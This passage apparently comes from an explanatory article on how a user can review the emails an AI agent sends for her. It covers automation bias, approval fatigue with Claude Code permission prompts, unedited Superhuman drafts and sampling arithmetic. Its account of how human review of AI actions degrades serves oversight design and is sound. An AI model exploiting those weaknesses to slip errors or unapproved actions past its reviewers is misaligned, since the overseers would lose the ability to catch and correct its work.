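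The effect has also appeared in email, though reading email differs from searching a picture in that a discount isn't hidden behind another object and Dana can reopen any message. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, had participants process 300 simulated messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they were rarest. Those participants were reading incoming mail, not checking replies sent in their names, so the size of the effect may differ for Dana.

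If it does carry over, Dana will probably catch a smaller share of the agent's mistakes as the agent improves and mistakes become rarer. Flags can help because they raise the share of errors among the messages she reads closely. If software flags ten messages out of 200 and three of those are wrong, the error rate among the flagged messages is 30%.

Airports also keep screeners alert by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Dana's software could similarly add an invented message with a known mistake to her digest now and then, and tell her it was invented as soon as she has judged it. This would also measure how many errors she misses, which she has no other easy way to learn. The software must never send the invented message or leave it in her records.

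### Trusting the software that checks

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. It can lead them to overlook problems because the aid didn't report them, or to follow the aid's advice when it is wrong.

In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an aid that was usually right but failed to report a few events. They missed about 41% of those events, while students without the aid missed about 3%. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about 65% of the time, even though their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong.

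Professionals make these mistakes too. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed research on software that advises doctors and other clinicians. They pooled several of the studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

People can also trust software too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one who had done worse. Dana might trust her flagging software too much for months, then ignore it completely after one embarrassing miss or a week of false flags.

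The events the students missed are the closest match to a digest. Like a silent instrument, a line without a flag may lead Dana to think that nothing is wrong. This is especially a risk with tone, where software has the least information to judge by.

### Approval fatigue

People also pay less attention when an agent keeps asking for approval. Meta's executives told Axios this is why Muse doesn't ask about every small action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by default asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving."

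Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Techlicious quotes a figure of 93% from the company. Neither figure proves that users have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the commands were harmless.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that people in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of these commands (143 of 1,053), while an automated classifier stopped 89%. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures are secondhand, and Anthropic used them to promote the mode that replaces the prompts. The study also involved programmers reviewing technical commands, which can be much harder to judge than an email offering a 10% discount.

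Hyrax also cites the company's figure that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people haven't stopped caring. A plan describes a whole piece of work, which users may disagree with, whereas a prompt to approve a single command usually looks routine. Dana may likewise give more thought to one daily digest than to 24 separate questions, though no experiment has compared the two.

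### What an unedited draft proves

Superhuman's figures on unedited drafts are harder to interpret. In *Introducing*, the post announcing a new version of the feature, co-founder Rahul Vohra wrote that "40% of Auto Drafts are sent within 1 day, and 60% are sent unedited."

The 60% could be a share of all drafts or, as AI Central reads it, only of those sent within a day. Vohra doesn't explain how the company calculated the figure or how many users were involved.

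Users may have read a draft even if they didn't edit it, so the lack of edits doesn't show that they send most of these drafts without looking. The user has to choose to send each one, and a reply such as "Yes, Tuesday at 3 works" takes two seconds to check and may need no changes. According to AI Central, each draft also came with two alternative versions, so a user could read all three and send the best one unedited. Most drafts hadn't been sent after a day, and users may have reviewed some of those and rejected them.

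An edit also doesn't prove that someone read the whole message. Dana could fix the greeting and miss the discount two lines below it. To learn how carefully people read, Superhuman would have to plant mistakes in some drafts and count how many of those mistakes went out.

Some people avoid the work altogether. Siegler, who turns down the replies his agents draft, finds reviewing them "tedious" in itself.

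### Three ways to review 200 messages

Dana's 24 messages a day add up to 200 in a little over eight working days. A busier user's agent might send that many in a single day. Reading all 200 at 20 seconds each takes 67 minutes. Reading only ten flagged messages at a minute each takes ten minutes. Adding ten picked at random from the other 190, also at a minute each, brings the total to 20 minutes.

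To compare what each method catches, suppose that four of the 200 messages contain an error. Dana recognizes half of the errors she reads at 20 seconds, and 80% of those she spends a minute on. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for sent messages. The result depends on how many of the four errors the software flagged:

| Method | Time | Errors caught if the software flagged three | Errors caught if it flagged one |
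|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything quickly | 67 minutes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Read only the flagged messages | 10 minutes | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Read the flagged messages and ten at random | 20 minutes | 2.4 | 0.9 |

With good software, Dana catches more errors in ten minutes than in 67, because she spends the time where the errors are. With poor software, she catches less than half as many. Under these assumptions, reading only the flagged messages catches more errors than reading everything if the software flags more than 62.5% of them (0.5 / 0.8).

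The ten random messages barely change how many errors she catches. Like the three random messages a day in her digest, they are included to show her how much the software misses, and so which of the last two columns applies to her.

At 20 seconds each, Dana's 24 messages would take her eight minutes a day to read, so she can reasonably read them all. Reviewing only flagged messages and a random sample suits a larger outbox, or a user who knows they will start to skim.

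### How little ten messages can prove

Suppose Dana reads her ten random messages and finds nothing wrong. If a share *q* of the unflagged messages contains an error, and she recognizes every error she reads, her chance of drawing ten good messages is about:

(1 − q)¹⁰

That chance stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 26%. By the usual 95% standard, a clean sample of ten therefore can't rule out that a quarter of the unflagged messages, nearly 50 of the 190, contain mistakes. Larger samples narrow the range:

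| Random messages read, all of them good | Highest error rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If Dana samples ten messages from every 200, she will need about a year to reach 300 sampled messages. Someone whose agent sends 200 a day would get there in 30 days. They can combine samples from different weeks only while the agent, its instructions and the flagging software stay roughly the same. After a major update, the count should start again.

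The range is even wider if she misses some errors. If she recognizes only half of the errors she reads, finding none in ten messages is consistent with an error rate of up to 52%.

A small sample is also unlikely to include any errors if there are only a few. If the software missed one message among the 190, a random sample of ten has about a 5% chance of including it. If it missed four, the chance of including at least one is about 20%.

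Finding an error is much more informative than finding none. One bad message among the ten random ones suggests that about 19 of the 190 are bad, though the true number could be as low as one or higher than 80. Either way, the software has missed something, and Dana should look for more errors of the same kind, because agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests tended to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. If the bad message waives a late fee, she can search the other 180 for "late fee" in a minute.

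She should also write down her verdict on each sampled message. The three answers on Yan's final screen would be enough. "Not sure" is useful for judging tone, because she may need to reread the customer's question before deciding. The software shouldn't show her its assessment until she has answered, or she may just agree with it.
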